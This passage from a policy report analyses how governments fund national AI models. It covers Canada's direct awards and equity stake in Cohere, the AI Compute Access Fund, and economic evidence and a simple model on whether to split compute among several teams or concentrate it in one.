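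In July, Vaishnaw told the lower house that the mission had supported 237 projects with 9.3 million GPU-hours (ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026)). Sarvam's award alone was nearly twice that, so the total must leave out at least some of the model developers, who received the largest awards.

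## Canada's direct funding of Cohere

Canada launched a C$700 million fund for AI computing power on 5 December 2024 and named Cohere as its first recipient the next day. Cohere is a Toronto company that has built language models for businesses and governments since 2019. Without an open contest, Canada promised it up to C$240 million (about US$170 million), more than South Korea had budgeted for its entire contest. In October 2026 the federal government committed up to C$1.6 billion more to buy shares in the company, also without an open contest.

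### A third of the fund in one day

The fund, called the AI Compute Challenge, helps to pay for new or larger data centres. It belongs to the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, for which the government had set aside C$2 billion in its 2024 budget. In March 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) listed the main parts:

| Part | Maximum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Compute Challenge | C$700 million | Data centres built by companies, universities and others |
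| AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program | C$705 million | A public supercomputer for researchers |
| Short-term upgrades | C$200 million | Existing public machines |
| AI Compute Access Fund | C$300 million | Compute purchases by smaller companies |

The challenge's application process favours Canadian projects with a high return on public money. Cohere can't have gone through it in a day, so the company and the government must have been talking earlier. Chrystia Freeland, then deputy prime minister, presented the award as the first use of the C$700 million, according to the Government of Canada's *Remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister announcing $240 million for Cohere* (2024). The award took just over a third of the fund before other companies had a real chance to apply.

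Canada could have run a short open call in the three months after its December announcement and lost little or no time, though speed is the usual defence of a direct award. The announcement left much unsettled, and officials and Cohere spent those months negotiating an agreement dated 10 March 2025. South Korea took only about six weeks to go from an open call to choosing five teams.

### What C$240 million buys

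The federal grants register, in an entry whose title begins *Advancing state-of-the-art Enterprise Artificial Intelligence*, classes the money as a "partially conditionally repayable contribution" from ISED, the federal industry department. A contribution is money that the government pays towards agreed costs, with conditions attached. "Conditionally repayable" means that the company owes money back only if something specified in the contract happens, such as a rise in its revenue, and "partially" means that this applies to only some of the sum. The register doesn't give what would trigger repayment or how much is repayable. The agreement runs until April 2049, probably to allow time for repayments, since today's chips will have stopped being useful long before then. The entry doesn't mention the government receiving shares in Cohere.

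Cohere will buy computing power from CoreWeave, an American cloud company that builds and runs the data centre, rather than build or own the site itself (Hemmadi, 2025, *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere’s $725M Canadian AI compute plan*). The state covers up to a third of the C$725 million cost. Cohere is the anchor tenant, a large customer whose commitment makes the building worth financing, and other companies can rent the remaining capacity. The agreement's title also includes the phrase "annotator workforce", meaning people who write and mark training examples, so some of the money is for staff.

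At the commercial prices used earlier, C$240 million would rent about 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly seven times what 1,000 B200s supply in six months. The full C$725 million would rent about 3 × 10²⁶. These are upper limits on training compute, because Cohere also needs compute to serve its customers. Even so, the award is far larger than what any single team has received from the EU's contests.

The published conditions on Cohere's award are limited. The register's expected result is that a data centre provider will invest in Canada with Cohere as its anchor customer. The register doesn't specify a number of jobs, where Cohere must keep customers' data, or a standard for the models. The unpublished contract may well include more requirements. ISED's *Impact report* counts 113,000 jobs that companies had promised to create or keep in agreements under the Strategic Innovation Fund, the programme that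 formally pays for Cohere's award.

It is also hard to tell what Canada had paid for by late 2026. The register gives the agreement's value but no payments. In March 2025 officials had assurances that the data centre would open that year, though nobody had announced its location. ISED's *Strategic Response Fund*, a later statement that uses the programme's new name, puts it in Cambridge, Ontario, and still describes Cohere as a future tenant. The government doesn't appear to have published an opening date, the number of chips or the amount Cohere has rented.

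### Was Cohere the only candidate?

A senior official told Hemmadi that Cohere was the only Canadian AI company big enough on its own to justify a cloud company building new infrastructure in the country. Nick Frosst, a Cohere co-founder, said the company trained its models abroad because it couldn't get the compute it needed in Canada. The official wanted the deal to tie Cohere to the Canadian market.

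This argument is plausible because an operator is much more likely to build when it already has a large customer, and Canada had few companies that could be one. But it considers only companies that could fill that role on their own. Several smaller developers might have shared a data centre, perhaps with a university or a bank, and only an open call would have shown whether such a group existed. Even if Cohere had won, a call would have let officials compare what different bidders offered for C$240 million.

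The government also argued that its money would attract much more private investment. In the Government of Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024), Freeland described the award as "crowding in a multi-billion dollar private investment". The size of the effect depends on which spending is counted. The C$725 million project includes about two dollars of other money for every public dollar, while the Strategic Innovation Fund's average is almost nine, according to ISED. If CoreWeave's spending on the data centre is also counted, Cohere's award would reach that average with a total of about C$2.2 billion in private money.

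Neither ratio measures what the award caused. Cohere needed a lot of compute anyway, and CoreWeave was building data centres in several countries. The subsidy probably affected where the data centre was built more than whether Cohere bought the computing power. Influencing the location may be worth paying for, but it is a smaller benefit than billions of dollars in new investment.

### Public money for an American operator

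Some Canadian data centre operators complained that the programme was helping to finance an American rival. Frosst said Cohere had chosen CoreWeave through a competitive process, and the official said the choice was up to Cohere. A private company therefore ran the competition, and the losing bidders had sought to supply Cohere rather than to receive the award.

A Canadian operator would also have sent much of the money abroad, since it would have bought its chips from Nvidia or another foreign company. Canada still gave up the operator's profit, some experience of running large AI sites, and legal control. Legal control matters most for Cohere's business because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when the servers are in another country. That is a minor problem when Cohere trains a model on public text. It is more serious for banks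 and government departments, yet Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said the project would help such regulated industries with data sovereignty.

Policy has since moved towards the critics' position. The official expected later awards to favour projects in which Canadian companies supply the compute instead of buying it. In June 2026 the government published a new AI strategy, in which it pledged to bring 500 megawatts of its own AI computing online, according to *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* (Stan, 2026). That is five times the capacity of the 100-megawatt data centre used in the earlier cost estimates.

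### From a contribution to shares

The same official had called the 2025 deal a likely one-off for the compute programme in its size and structure. Public support for Cohere kept growing by other routes:

- In September 2025, the state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada joined a funding round that valued the company at about US$7 billion (Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025)).
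- Around the same time, the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, said of Cohere that "we will make it a Canadian champion". Scott (2026), in *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, treats this as a sharp change in policy.
- On 29 October 2026, the prime minister, Mark Carney, announced the planned investment of up to C$1.6 billion.

The shares are part of a round in which Cohere hopes to raise C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. The government hasn't published the size of its stake, but C$1.6 billion would buy about 4.5% of the company if the valuation includes the new money, and about 3.7% if it doesn't. Scott reports that the purchase is probably the largest federal investment in the shares of a single private technology company.

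Buying shares corrects one weakness of the first award by letting taxpayers gain if Cohere grows further. Nothing in the register gives them a share of any rise in the company's value in return for their C$240 million. Cohere's valuation has already risen to more than three times its September 2025 level, partly through a merger and new investment, so taxpayers are now buying at a much higher price.

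The second deal also has clearer conditions. The Prime Minister of Canada's statement, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere* (2026), lists at least 1,000 new technical jobs and at least C$1.7 billion for additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030, along with research partnerships and continued work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Cohere must also stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada. The government will pay in stages and require regular progress reports.

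Outsiders can check most of these conditions, which is an improvement. But the compute condition is less demanding than it looks. The required sum is less than a quarter of the round Cohere hopes to raise and only C$100 million more than the maximum public investment, so Cohere could almost meet the condition with the government's money alone. And Cohere only has to "commit" the sum by 2030, which need not mean spending it by then.

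None of the published conditions covers the quality of Cohere's models, so the company could meet them all without training a model that anyone would choose over a foreign one. A yearly comparison with leading models would at least let Canadians see whether Cohere was keeping up.

Cohere's business gives some reason to think it can survive without being at the frontier. Its products include the Command A text models, tools for searching company documents, and North, a platform for AI agents, according to PSP Investments, a public-sector pension manager that owns Cohere shares. Patrick Pichette, a partner at the investment firm Inovia who joined Cohere's board, told The Logic in 2025 that it was "making money on every contract". Pichette spoke as an investor, and a company can profit on each contract while losing money overall on research and training. Carney's office expects the new money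 to pay for "far more advanced models", but the whole C$7 billion round is about a tenth of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

Opposition politicians asked why a company that attracts billions in private money needs government funding. Adam Chambers, a Conservative member of parliament, argued that if the terms were good, private investors should have provided enough capital, and asked what gap the government was filling (McIntyre, 2026, *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*). The AI minister, Evan Solomon, has described government stakes like this one as part of a strategy to keep AI companies in Canada, according to *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026).

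Solomon has identified a gap, because most private investors care about returns, not about where a company has its offices. But if the reason for investing is to keep Cohere Canadian, taxpayers are mainly buying the terms that keep it there. The Canada Development Investment Corporation, the state company that negotiated the deal, declined to disclose the terms.

### If Cohere changes hands

Cohere's ownership has changed since the first award. In April 2026 it announced a merger with Aleph Alpha, a German AI developer (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*). Schwarz Group, the German retail company that owns the Lidl supermarkets and a major investor in Aleph Alpha, is leading the new funding round. These changes may well be good for Cohere, which gains European customers and capital. But the public entry for the C$240 million award, which was signed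 13 months before the merger announcement, does not show whether Canada had to approve such a change in ownership.

Leslyn Lewis, the Conservative critic for AI, asked what would happen if someone bought Cohere or if it missed its commitments. The published terms cover very little of this. A foreign buyer could keep the Canadian incorporation and headquarters while moving the training, the senior researchers and the rights to the models elsewhere. The government can withhold later payments, but it loses that protection once it has made the last one. After that, a stake of around 4% couldn't normally block a sale unless the shares carried a special veto.

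Under the Investment Canada Act, ministers can review foreign takeovers and block those that threaten national security. They would have this power over a takeover of Cohere even without the government's C$1.6 billion investment.

Rights to the models themselves would offer better protection. India's call gave the government a permanent licence for public use, and Japan's funding agency keeps the intellectual property from Noetra's model development. Either arrangement would leave the country with a working model if the company were sold. Canada could have asked for a similar licence that took effect only after a foreign takeover, which would place little burden on Cohere as long as it stayed Canadian.

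Dependence on one company makes any of these terms harder to enforce. If Cohere misses a target, stopping payment would weaken Canada's only large developer and reduce the value of the government's own shares. Cohere also has good access to the people who would decide whether to stop paying. IJF, a Canadian investigative journalism organisation, found that the company had registered to lobby nine government bodies, including the Prime Minister's Office, about the G7 summit and leadership on AI. Such lobbying is legal and ordinary, but Canada has no second developer of similar size to argue the other side.

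### Open applications for smaller companies

The AI Compute Access Fund, part of the same strategy, instead took applications, from 25 June to 31 July 2025, for projects with compute costs between C$100,000 and C$5 million. Applicants had to be developing an AI product and already have an agreement with a compute supplier. In its first round, the fund covered two-thirds of the cost of Canadian services and half the cost of foreign ones, according to ISED's *AI Compute Access Fund*.

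| | Cohere | AI Compute Access Fund |
|---|---|---|
| How recipients were chosen | Negotiation | Call for applications |
| Public money committed | C$240 million, plus up to C$1.6 billion for shares | C$118 million |
| Recipients | 1 | 89 |
| Time to a decision | Announced one day after the launch | 9 to 16 months after the deadline |

The Government of Canada (2026) announced the first 44 awards in May, worth C$66 million. Officials had assessed applications for technical feasibility, commercial potential, risk and benefits to Canada. ISED's *Update on AI Compute Access Fund Project Selection* (2026) shows that the selection also went to the minister for a decision on 23 April, so politicians are still involved in the choice even when there is a call for applications. Another 45 companies received C$52 million in November. The 89 awards average about C$1.3 million, and Cohere's first award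 was twice their total.

The government has described the applications only as "numerous", so outsiders can't calculate the success rate. Riehl (2026) reports in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* that demand far exceeded the original C$300 million. Yet 16 months after the deadline, the fund had committed less than 40% of that sum. Slow assessment seems a more likely reason than weak applications, since the May announcement promised further offers as assessments finished. The government has now added C$700 million to the fund, but that won't help much if there are too few assessors.

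Slow decisions can also send subsidies to companies that no longer need them. One of the November recipients, the surveillance software company Solink, had raised more than US$100 million about a month earlier. It may have needed help when applications closed in 2025, but by the time of the award it could presumably have paid for the computing power itself.

The new phase covers up to 80% of the cost when a company uses a Canadian-owned provider and up to 50% otherwise. At those maximum rates, the company pays 20 cents on the dollar with a Canadian provider and 50 cents with a foreign one, so the Canadian provider could charge two and a half times as much before the company would save by switching. Under the old rates, the limit was one and a half times. The larger subsidy should create demand for Canadian data centres, but it also gives them room to raise prices at the fund's expense. Officials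 could limit such increases by capping the hourly price they will subsidise, as India does through its auctions.

A company that rented from CoreWeave's Ontario data centre would presumably now get only the lower rate, because CoreWeave is American. The government would be discouraging small companies from using the data centre where it paid Cohere to be the anchor customer.

The first call under the new rules is for health and life sciences companies, with applications due by 4 January 2027 (Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*). A project's compute costs are still limited to C$5 million. At the usual prices, C$5 million buys about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or a seventh of what one South Korean team gets in six months. That is enough to adapt an existing model or train a small one, but not enough for a company to become a second Cohere. Solomon has said there will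 be more equity investments, so negotiating one is probably a Canadian rival to Cohere's best hope of large-scale public support.

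## When dividing computing power beats concentrating it

Canada has backed Cohere with more public money than 89 smaller companies received combined. Every government in this field faces this kind of choice, because a fixed number of chips can train one large model or several smaller ones. Economists have studied similar choices since the 1950s, mostly for weapons, inventions and software. Their work supports a compromise in which a few teams compete in a short, cheap trial and the best one then gets nearly all the chips. This works only if judges can tell which team is best. Permanently splitting the chips equally is worthwhile only if the teams differ greatly in how well they use them.

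### The case for parallel research

Nelson set out the basic argument in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), a study for RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. (He published a journal version in 1961.) He thought parallel projects made most sense when the air force wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure which approach would work best, and could build prototypes for little money compared with the whole system. The air force could then pay for several early designs, learn from them and put most of its money into one. RAND's summary of the study adds that a buyer may even benefit from developing several complete systems and testing them before awarding the production contract.

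AI training only partly meets the condition that prototypes be cheap. A prototype fighter aircraft costs little next to a fleet of several hundred, but nearly all the cost of training a language model goes into the first copy, because copying the weights costs almost nothing. Nelson's argument therefore supports several small pilot models much better than several full-sized ones. Using a simulated "dartboard experiment" in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) similarly found that when a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest, the best number of attempts falls as the cost of each attempt rises.

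The main drawback of parallel work is duplication. Three teams may clean the same web pages, test the same training settings and fix the same hardware faults, and the state pays each time. The state can avoid some of this by buying data for all the teams to share, as South Korea did. Some duplication is deliberate, though, because the only way to find out which of two designs is better is to try both.

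### Why contest theory favours so few entrants

Competitors can also reduce each other's effort. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, considers research where the sponsor can't observe how hard researchers work and a court can't verify how good their results are, which often makes an ordinary contract impossible. A tournament avoids this problem by promising a fixed prize to whoever does best. But Taylor concluded that the sponsor should restrict entry, because each researcher does less as the number of contestants grows.

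A standard textbook contest shows why. Suppose k identical teams compete for a prize worth V, and each team's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Each team then does best by spending:

effort per team = V × (k − 1) ÷ k²

Each team spends 0.25V when there are two teams, 0.22V when there are three and 0.16V when there are five. Total effort still rises, from 0.5V with two teams to 0.8V with five, but a sponsor who wants only the best entry gets little from the losers' work. With one team the formula gives zero, because a team without a rival wins whatever it spends.

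Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, found that two is the best number of contestants for a large class of contests. Choosing the right two is therefore very important. Ordinary auctions for the places generally don't pick the strongest entrants, so Fullerton and McAfee designed one that does. Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, also found that two is best. In their design, the buyer invites two suppliers to innovate, and each then names the prize it wants. If one supplier is clearly stronger, the buyer should handicap it, because a one-sided contest gives neither supplier much reason to try.

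These results apply only partly to AI. Che and Gale assume that innovators can't profit by selling their innovations directly, but AI developers can. LG or Upstage would have good reasons to build a better model even with a poor chance of winning the next round. A government that supplies the chips can also monitor some of the effort by checking how much computing power a team uses and reading the training logs, though it can't easily tell whether a company has assigned its best engineers. Weak effort is therefore probably a smaller problem in an AI contest than in these papers, but it's unlikely to disappear.

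### What extra rivals did in software contests

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects with records of 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems and competed for rank within virtual rooms of up to 20 people, almost all of which held at least 15. The number varied largely because some people who signed up didn't appear, and their absence had little to do with the problem they would have faced. The researchers compared rooms that worked on the same problem and adjusted for the contestants' past ratings.

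Each additional rival lowered the average score by about 5 points, on problems typically worth 250 to 1,000. The best score in the room fell by only 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The type of problem made a large difference:

| Effect of one more rival | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Problems from one field, with a standard method | −8.1 | −5.5 |
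| Problems that combine several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

The 2.2-point gain might not be real, because it is the sum of two estimates with larger margins of error. A safer reading is that more rivals hurt the best result on routine problems and do little or no harm on uncertain ones. *Creativity Under Fire* (Gross, 2018) found a related pattern in logo design contests. More competition led designers to try original ideas instead of adjusting their earlier work, but heavy competition made them stop investing effort.

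The TopCoder results are good evidence about effort but poor evidence about how to divide chips, because every programmer had a computer and adding a sixteenth contestant took nothing from the other fifteen. When a government with a fixed budget adds a team, the other teams get fewer chips. The data are also almost no help in choosing between one team and five. The finding about uncertainty still seems useful. The case for funding ten teams is stronger in SPRIND's contest for untested methods than in a contest where everyone trains a similar language model.

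### A model of splitting the chips

A simple model can put the loss of chips and the benefit of several attempts on the same scale. It is an illustration, with assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic short. Suppose that:

capability = α × ln(compute) + q

Here q is the team's skill, which follows a bell curve across teams with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The number α sets how much capability rises with compute. Because of the logarithm (ln), every doubling of compute adds the same amount to capability, 0.69α.

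If the government gives all its chips to one team chosen at random, the team's expected skill is zero. If it splits the chips equally among k teams, each team's model loses α × ln(k). But the government can then use the best of the k models, and the best of several random draws is usually well above average.

| Teams | Loss from smaller shares | Gain from having the best of several | σ/α at which splitting breaks even |
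|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69α | 0.56σ | 1.23 |
| 3 | 1.10α | 0.85σ | 1.30 |
| 5 | 1.61α | 1.16σ | 1.38 |

Splitting therefore beats concentrating only if the ratio σ/α exceeds the figure in the last column. At a ratio of 1.23, a team one standard deviation above average gets as much from its chips as an average team would get from 3.4 times as many. This condition is demanding, and it gets harder to meet with each extra team.

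### How much do teams differ?

The best available evidence on the ratio comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). The paper covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with data on each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It separates the effect of compute from the effects of release date and developer.

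With scores adjusted for lucky guesses, a model that scores 50% would have scored an estimated 44% with half the compute and 37% with a fifth of it. Developers also differed in how much they got out of their compute. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much as small developers did, and Microsoft got 60 times as much as they did.

The standard deviation of the estimates for the ten major developers implies a σ/α of about 1.1, slightly too low to justify even a two-way split. For the larger half of these developers' models, the benefit from extra compute was smaller. The same calculation for that half (without Nvidia, the reference point in that estimate) gives about 1.3, which is close to break-even. Both figures are probably too high, because errors in the estimates make developers look more different than they are. Some developers also train small models on the answers of larger ones, which makes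 these developers look more efficient than they are if the estimates leave out the larger model's compute.

The paper also reports a larger figure, for variation between models from the same developer, which helps the case for concentration. After accounting for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. A single company with all the chips could exploit this variation by training several small models and scaling up the best one. If the variation follows a bell curve, it implies a σ/α of 1.45, which would justify splitting the chips among five teams only if it came from differences between teams.

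Mertens and colleagues also found that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, and concluded that developers without enough of it will probably fall behind. This is a strong argument for a large budget but a weaker one against dividing it, because the compute behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period they studied, whereas a split among three teams reduces each team's compute by a factor of three. In the units of the model, the growth added 8.5α and the split subtracts 1.1α. Korean officials' argument for pooling has the same weakness.

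All of this evidence comes from models that predate most of the recent growth in reinforcement learning, and the compute figures for many closed models are outsiders' guesses, so a ratio of around 1 is a rough guide at best.

### A short trial changes the result

The government can split the chips temporarily. Suppose five teams share 30% of the budget in a trial and the best team then gets the other 70%. The final model loses only 0.36α compared with full concentration, because ln(1/0.7) is 0.36. If the trial identifies the best team perfectly, the gain is still 1.16σ. The trial is then worthwhile whenever σ/α exceeds about 0.31, far below the 1.38 that a permanent five-way split requires. If the winner can build on its trial model instead of starting again, the 6% of the budget it used in the trial also contributes to the final model, and the threshold drops to 0.24.

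The same arithmetic gives a sensible number of teams. With 6% of the budget for each team in the trial, the results are:

| Teams in the trial | Share of budget used | σ/α at which the trial pays | σ/α at which the last team added pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 24% | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 30% | 0.31 | 0.62 |

If the ratio is around 1, even the fifth team is worth its cost, but at 0.5 the government should stop at four. These numbers are higher than the two contestants of tournament theory because the model assumes that teams don't reduce their effort when rivals join.

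The benefit comes from the large increase at the end. In this example the winner goes from 6% of the budget to 70%, nearly twelve times as much. In South Korea's contest, each finalist will have only about 30% more GPUs than a second-stage team had, so the state pays for an expensive trial and leaves most of what it learns unused. The frontier project, with ten times as many chips, could provide the larger increase if it gave real weight to the contest's results. SPRIND's contest is closer to the efficient design, since its maximum award per team rises fivefold between the first stage and the last.

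### When the judges pick the wrong team

No trial identifies the best team perfectly. Let ρ be the correlation between the judges' scores and the teams' true quality, where 1 means perfect judging and 0 means picking at random. The expected gain from choosing among five teams shrinks from 1.16σ to 1.16ρσ, and the threshold for σ/α rises to 0.31/ρ. That is 0.38 when ρ is 0.8, 0.61 when it is 0.5, and 1.02 when it is 0.3. If σ/α is about 1, a trial is no longer worthwhile once the correlation falls to around 0.3.

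Written proposals may do worse than that. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) uses confidential rankings from a US Department of Energy programme that gives research grants to small companies. Three outside experts reviewed each proposal, and officials then ranked the applicants within each competition. Apart from the effect of the grant itself, a company's rank did not predict how well it did afterwards.

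AI proposals are probably somewhat easier to judge than the energy proposals, because many applicants have trained a model before, and a track record is better evidence than a start-up's plan for an untested solar technology. The energy officials also ranked applicants within narrow topics, where the plans may have been of similar quality. If AI proposals are just as hard to judge, a single-winner challenge like Europe's Frontier contest is little better than a lottery among qualified applicants.

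Even weak judgement of proposals is useful when many teams apply, because it uses no chips. If judges choose one of ten proposals with a correlation of only 0.2, the expected gain is 0.31σ, since the best of ten draws averages 1.54σ. A five-team trial with a correlation of 0.6 gains 0.70σ but loses 0.36α, so it beats the paper contest only if σ/α is above 0.91. This comparison assumes average teams in the trial, and the trial looks better if the judges also use the proposals to choose who takes part. Trials are therefore most valuable when proposals give little information about the teams, when teams differ a lot and when the tests are good.

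The quality of the tests deserves as much attention as the number of teams. In Korea, Motif led on the Artificial Analysis index but came last with users, so the two measures can't both closely track the same true quality. A larger trial usually gives better evidence, but it leaves fewer chips for the winner. Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the gain from a trial, and writing new test questions costs far less than a thousand GPUs.

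### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is probably that teams copy each other, which makes their attempts more alike and reduces the gain from having several. If the skill terms of any two teams have a correlation of r, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r at 0.5, the gain from taking the best of five falls from 1.16σ to 0.82σ. All four of South Korea's second-stage teams built mixture-of-experts language models, so their attempts were far from independent.

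The rules of a contest affect how varied the entries are. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Sabrina Howell's overview of research including her energy study, describes a comparison of two kinds of grant competition at the US Air Force. Most of the competitions specified the technology in detail, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 the air force also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought it would need. Winning an open competition made a company more likely to sell its technology to the military, raise venture capital and file original patents. Winning a tightly specified one had no measurable effect on any of these. Part of the difference came from who applied, but open awards also had larger effects among companies that entered both kinds of competition.

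An AI ministry has to set some rules so that it can compare the results. But the finding counts against rules like the EU's minimum of 400 billion parameters, which narrow the range of designs before anyone has tested them.

The model also includes only the value of the best final entry, but the losing teams' work has some value too, particularly if they publish it. Mertens and colleagues estimate that methods shared across the field had the same effect as 7.5 times more compute over the period they studied. A government can make up for some of the duplicated work by requiring every funded team to publish its methods, although commercial teams will resist giving away what distinguishes them from their rivals.

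The model also leaves out two facts that favour concentration. Capability in the model rises smoothly, but a hospital or a bank may need a minimum level of reliability, and three AI models that just miss it are worth less than one that passes. The second fact is that engineers are scarce. If splitting the chips also splits a small country's best researchers, average team quality will fall. But giving all the chips to one company won't by itself bring those researchers together, because those at other companies will stay there unless the companies form an alliance, as Japan's have in Noetra.

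### Many small grants or a few large ones

Howell's energy study also measured how the grants affected the companies that won. On average, a competition had about eleven applicants and fewer than two winners. The officials who ranked the applicants didn't know how many would win, so the companies just above and just below the cutoff for winning were very similar. Later differences between them were probably due to the grant. A first grant of $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning revenue from 52% to 63%.

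The effect on patents is positive, but its size is uncertain. The National Academies, summarising the 2017 journal version, put the increase in patents (weighted by how often others cite them) at 30% or more. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, put it at about 250% and also found that winners had about 19% more employees than they would have had otherwise.

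Winners could then apply for a second grant of $1 million, which did much less per dollar. It had no detectable effect on venture capital and a fairly small one on patents. Brown and Howell (2018), in *The Effect of DOE SBIR Grants on Firm Outcomes*, calculated that if the department had moved all $112 million of its 2012 money for second grants into first grants, it could have funded 750 more companies, and the programme's effect on patents would have been 2.5 times as large.

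There are two reasons to be cautious about this seemingly strong argument for dividing public money. First, almost 40% of first-stage winners never applied for the second grant, and a disproportionate number of them had already raised venture capital. The programme restricted eligibility for companies that were mostly investor-owned. The large grants therefore went to a weaker group, whose poor results may have been due more to the eligibility rules than to the size of the grant. Second, the calculation assumes that the 750 extra companies would have benefited as much as the actual winners did.

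Scale is the main obstacle to applying the result to AI. At the prices used earlier, $150,000 buys about 10²³ FLOP, roughly what BharatGen used to train its 2.9-billion-parameter model. That is enough to show that a new method works in a small model and to interest an investor. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, thought an award's prestige was unlikely to explain its effect, and the 2014 version favoured the explanation that the money let companies build a prototype. The study is therefore good support for cheap first stages and for Canada's small awards, but it has very little bearing on whether to divide a 10,000-chip cluster, because half of a large training run can't serve as a prototype.

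The benefits also went mainly to young companies and first-time winners. In the 2019 analysis, each previous award reduced the effect on patents by 20%. Programmes with repeated calls may therefore achieve less when they fund the same company again, as Japan's GENIAC has done with Turing, a four-time winner.

### Subsidies across a whole industry

Some governments care less about having one excellent model than about having a healthy AI industry. *Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion, Cai and colleagues, 2015) is the most relevant study for that aim. Using data on China's medium and large manufacturers from 1998 to 2007, they tested whether companies became more productive when the state spread subsidies more evenly within a sector. They left out each company's own subsidy when measuring the spread, to reduce the risk that successful companies were simply attracting subsidies.

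Productivity was about 3.9 percentage points higher when subsidies were spread very thinly than when they all went to one company. The difference was about 10 points for tax breaks and nearly 8 for cheap loans. The measure of spread is one minus the sum of the recipients' squared shares, so two equal recipients score 0.5 and five score 0.8. If the relationship is linear, moving from one recipient to two would bring half of the benefit, and moving from one to five would bring four-fifths.

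Aghion and colleagues' explanation is that companies prefer to avoid competing by making different things. Support for a whole sector draws them into direct competition, so they have to improve to stay ahead. Support for one company doesn't change what the others do. The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. They also expected subsidies to work better when cities aimed them at sectors that were already competitive, but they found no clear effect for subsidies and the opposite relationship for tax breaks.

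South Korea's drive into heavy and chemical industries in the 1970s would have been more successful without the rise in concentration and misallocated resources that came with it, according to a VoxDev summary of research by Minho Kim, Munseob Lee and Yongseok Shin.

These results concern the productivity of ordinary factories, most of which can operate well at a modest size. They describe the average company, but a frontier project depends on the best one. The support studied was money, which a company can combine with its own, rather than a scarce input that is useful only above a minimum quantity. The Chinese evidence therefore favors spreading support among companies that adapt and apply models, but not dividing the chips needed for a single frontier model.

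### The value of a second supplier

A government may also want two developers in case one fails. NASA made this choice when it needed a new way to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, having relied on Russian capsules since retiring the space shuttle in 2011. In 2014, after smaller funding rounds with several companies, it awarded contracts worth up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and up to $2.6 billion to SpaceX.

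SpaceX first carried astronauts in May 2020. Boeing didn't until June 2024, and its capsule then had thruster failures and helium leaks. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. If NASA had funded only Boeing, which was more established and had the larger contract, it would have depended on Russia to fly its astronauts for at least four more years.

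This is one case, and people remember it partly because the second supplier turned out to matter so much. NASA also had a bigger budget for two suppliers, and paid each company enough to build a complete capsule. A ministry with a fixed number of chips would have to give its first developer fewer in order to support a second. And NASA had no good substitute if both companies failed, whereas a country without its own frontier model can still use foreign ones, unless their developers or governments cut off access.

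Dividing computing power can still be worthwhile as insurance against failure. If each developer has a 30% chance of failing to produce a usable model, supporting two developers instead of one reduces the government's chance of ending up with nothing from 30% to 9%, provided that they fail for unrelated reasons. A second developer doesn't protect against a shared cause of failure, such as a late shipment of chips that both teams need.

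An equal split provides this protection but lowers the leading model's performance by 0.69α, whereas giving a standby team 10% of the chips lowers it by only 0.11α. The standby would have a ninth of the leader's compute, so its model would be clearly worse, but the team would keep its engineers in practice and could take over the full allocation if the leader failed. It would also give the government some bargaining power, because a ministry can credibly threaten to stop paying a developer that misses its targets only if another team could use the chips. Canada has no such alternative to Cohere. In Korea, the contest's two finalists could serve as standbys for the frontier project.

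## Speed, model quality and rivals across the programmes

A standby developer helps only if it can start quickly, and governments have taken between a day and seven months just to choose their first developer. The table shows the number of days from the opening of each call (for Canada, the launch of the fund) to the announcement of the winners, and from that announcement to the first model linked to an award.

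| Programme | Call to award (days) | Award to first model (days) | Applicants | Winners | Compute per winner (FLOP) | Best model so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Cohere | 1 | None clearly linked | No call | 1 | Up to 10²⁶ | None clearly linked |
| South Korea, national contest | 45 | 145 | 15 | 5 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ in the second stage | Motif 3, from a late entrant |
| Germany, SPRIND | 78 | None yet | Unpublished | 10 | Up to 2 × 10²⁴ in the first stage | None yet |
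| India, foundation models | 86 for Sarvam, 232 for BharatGen | About 300 for Sarvam | 506 | 12, later 20 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ for Sarvam | Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model |
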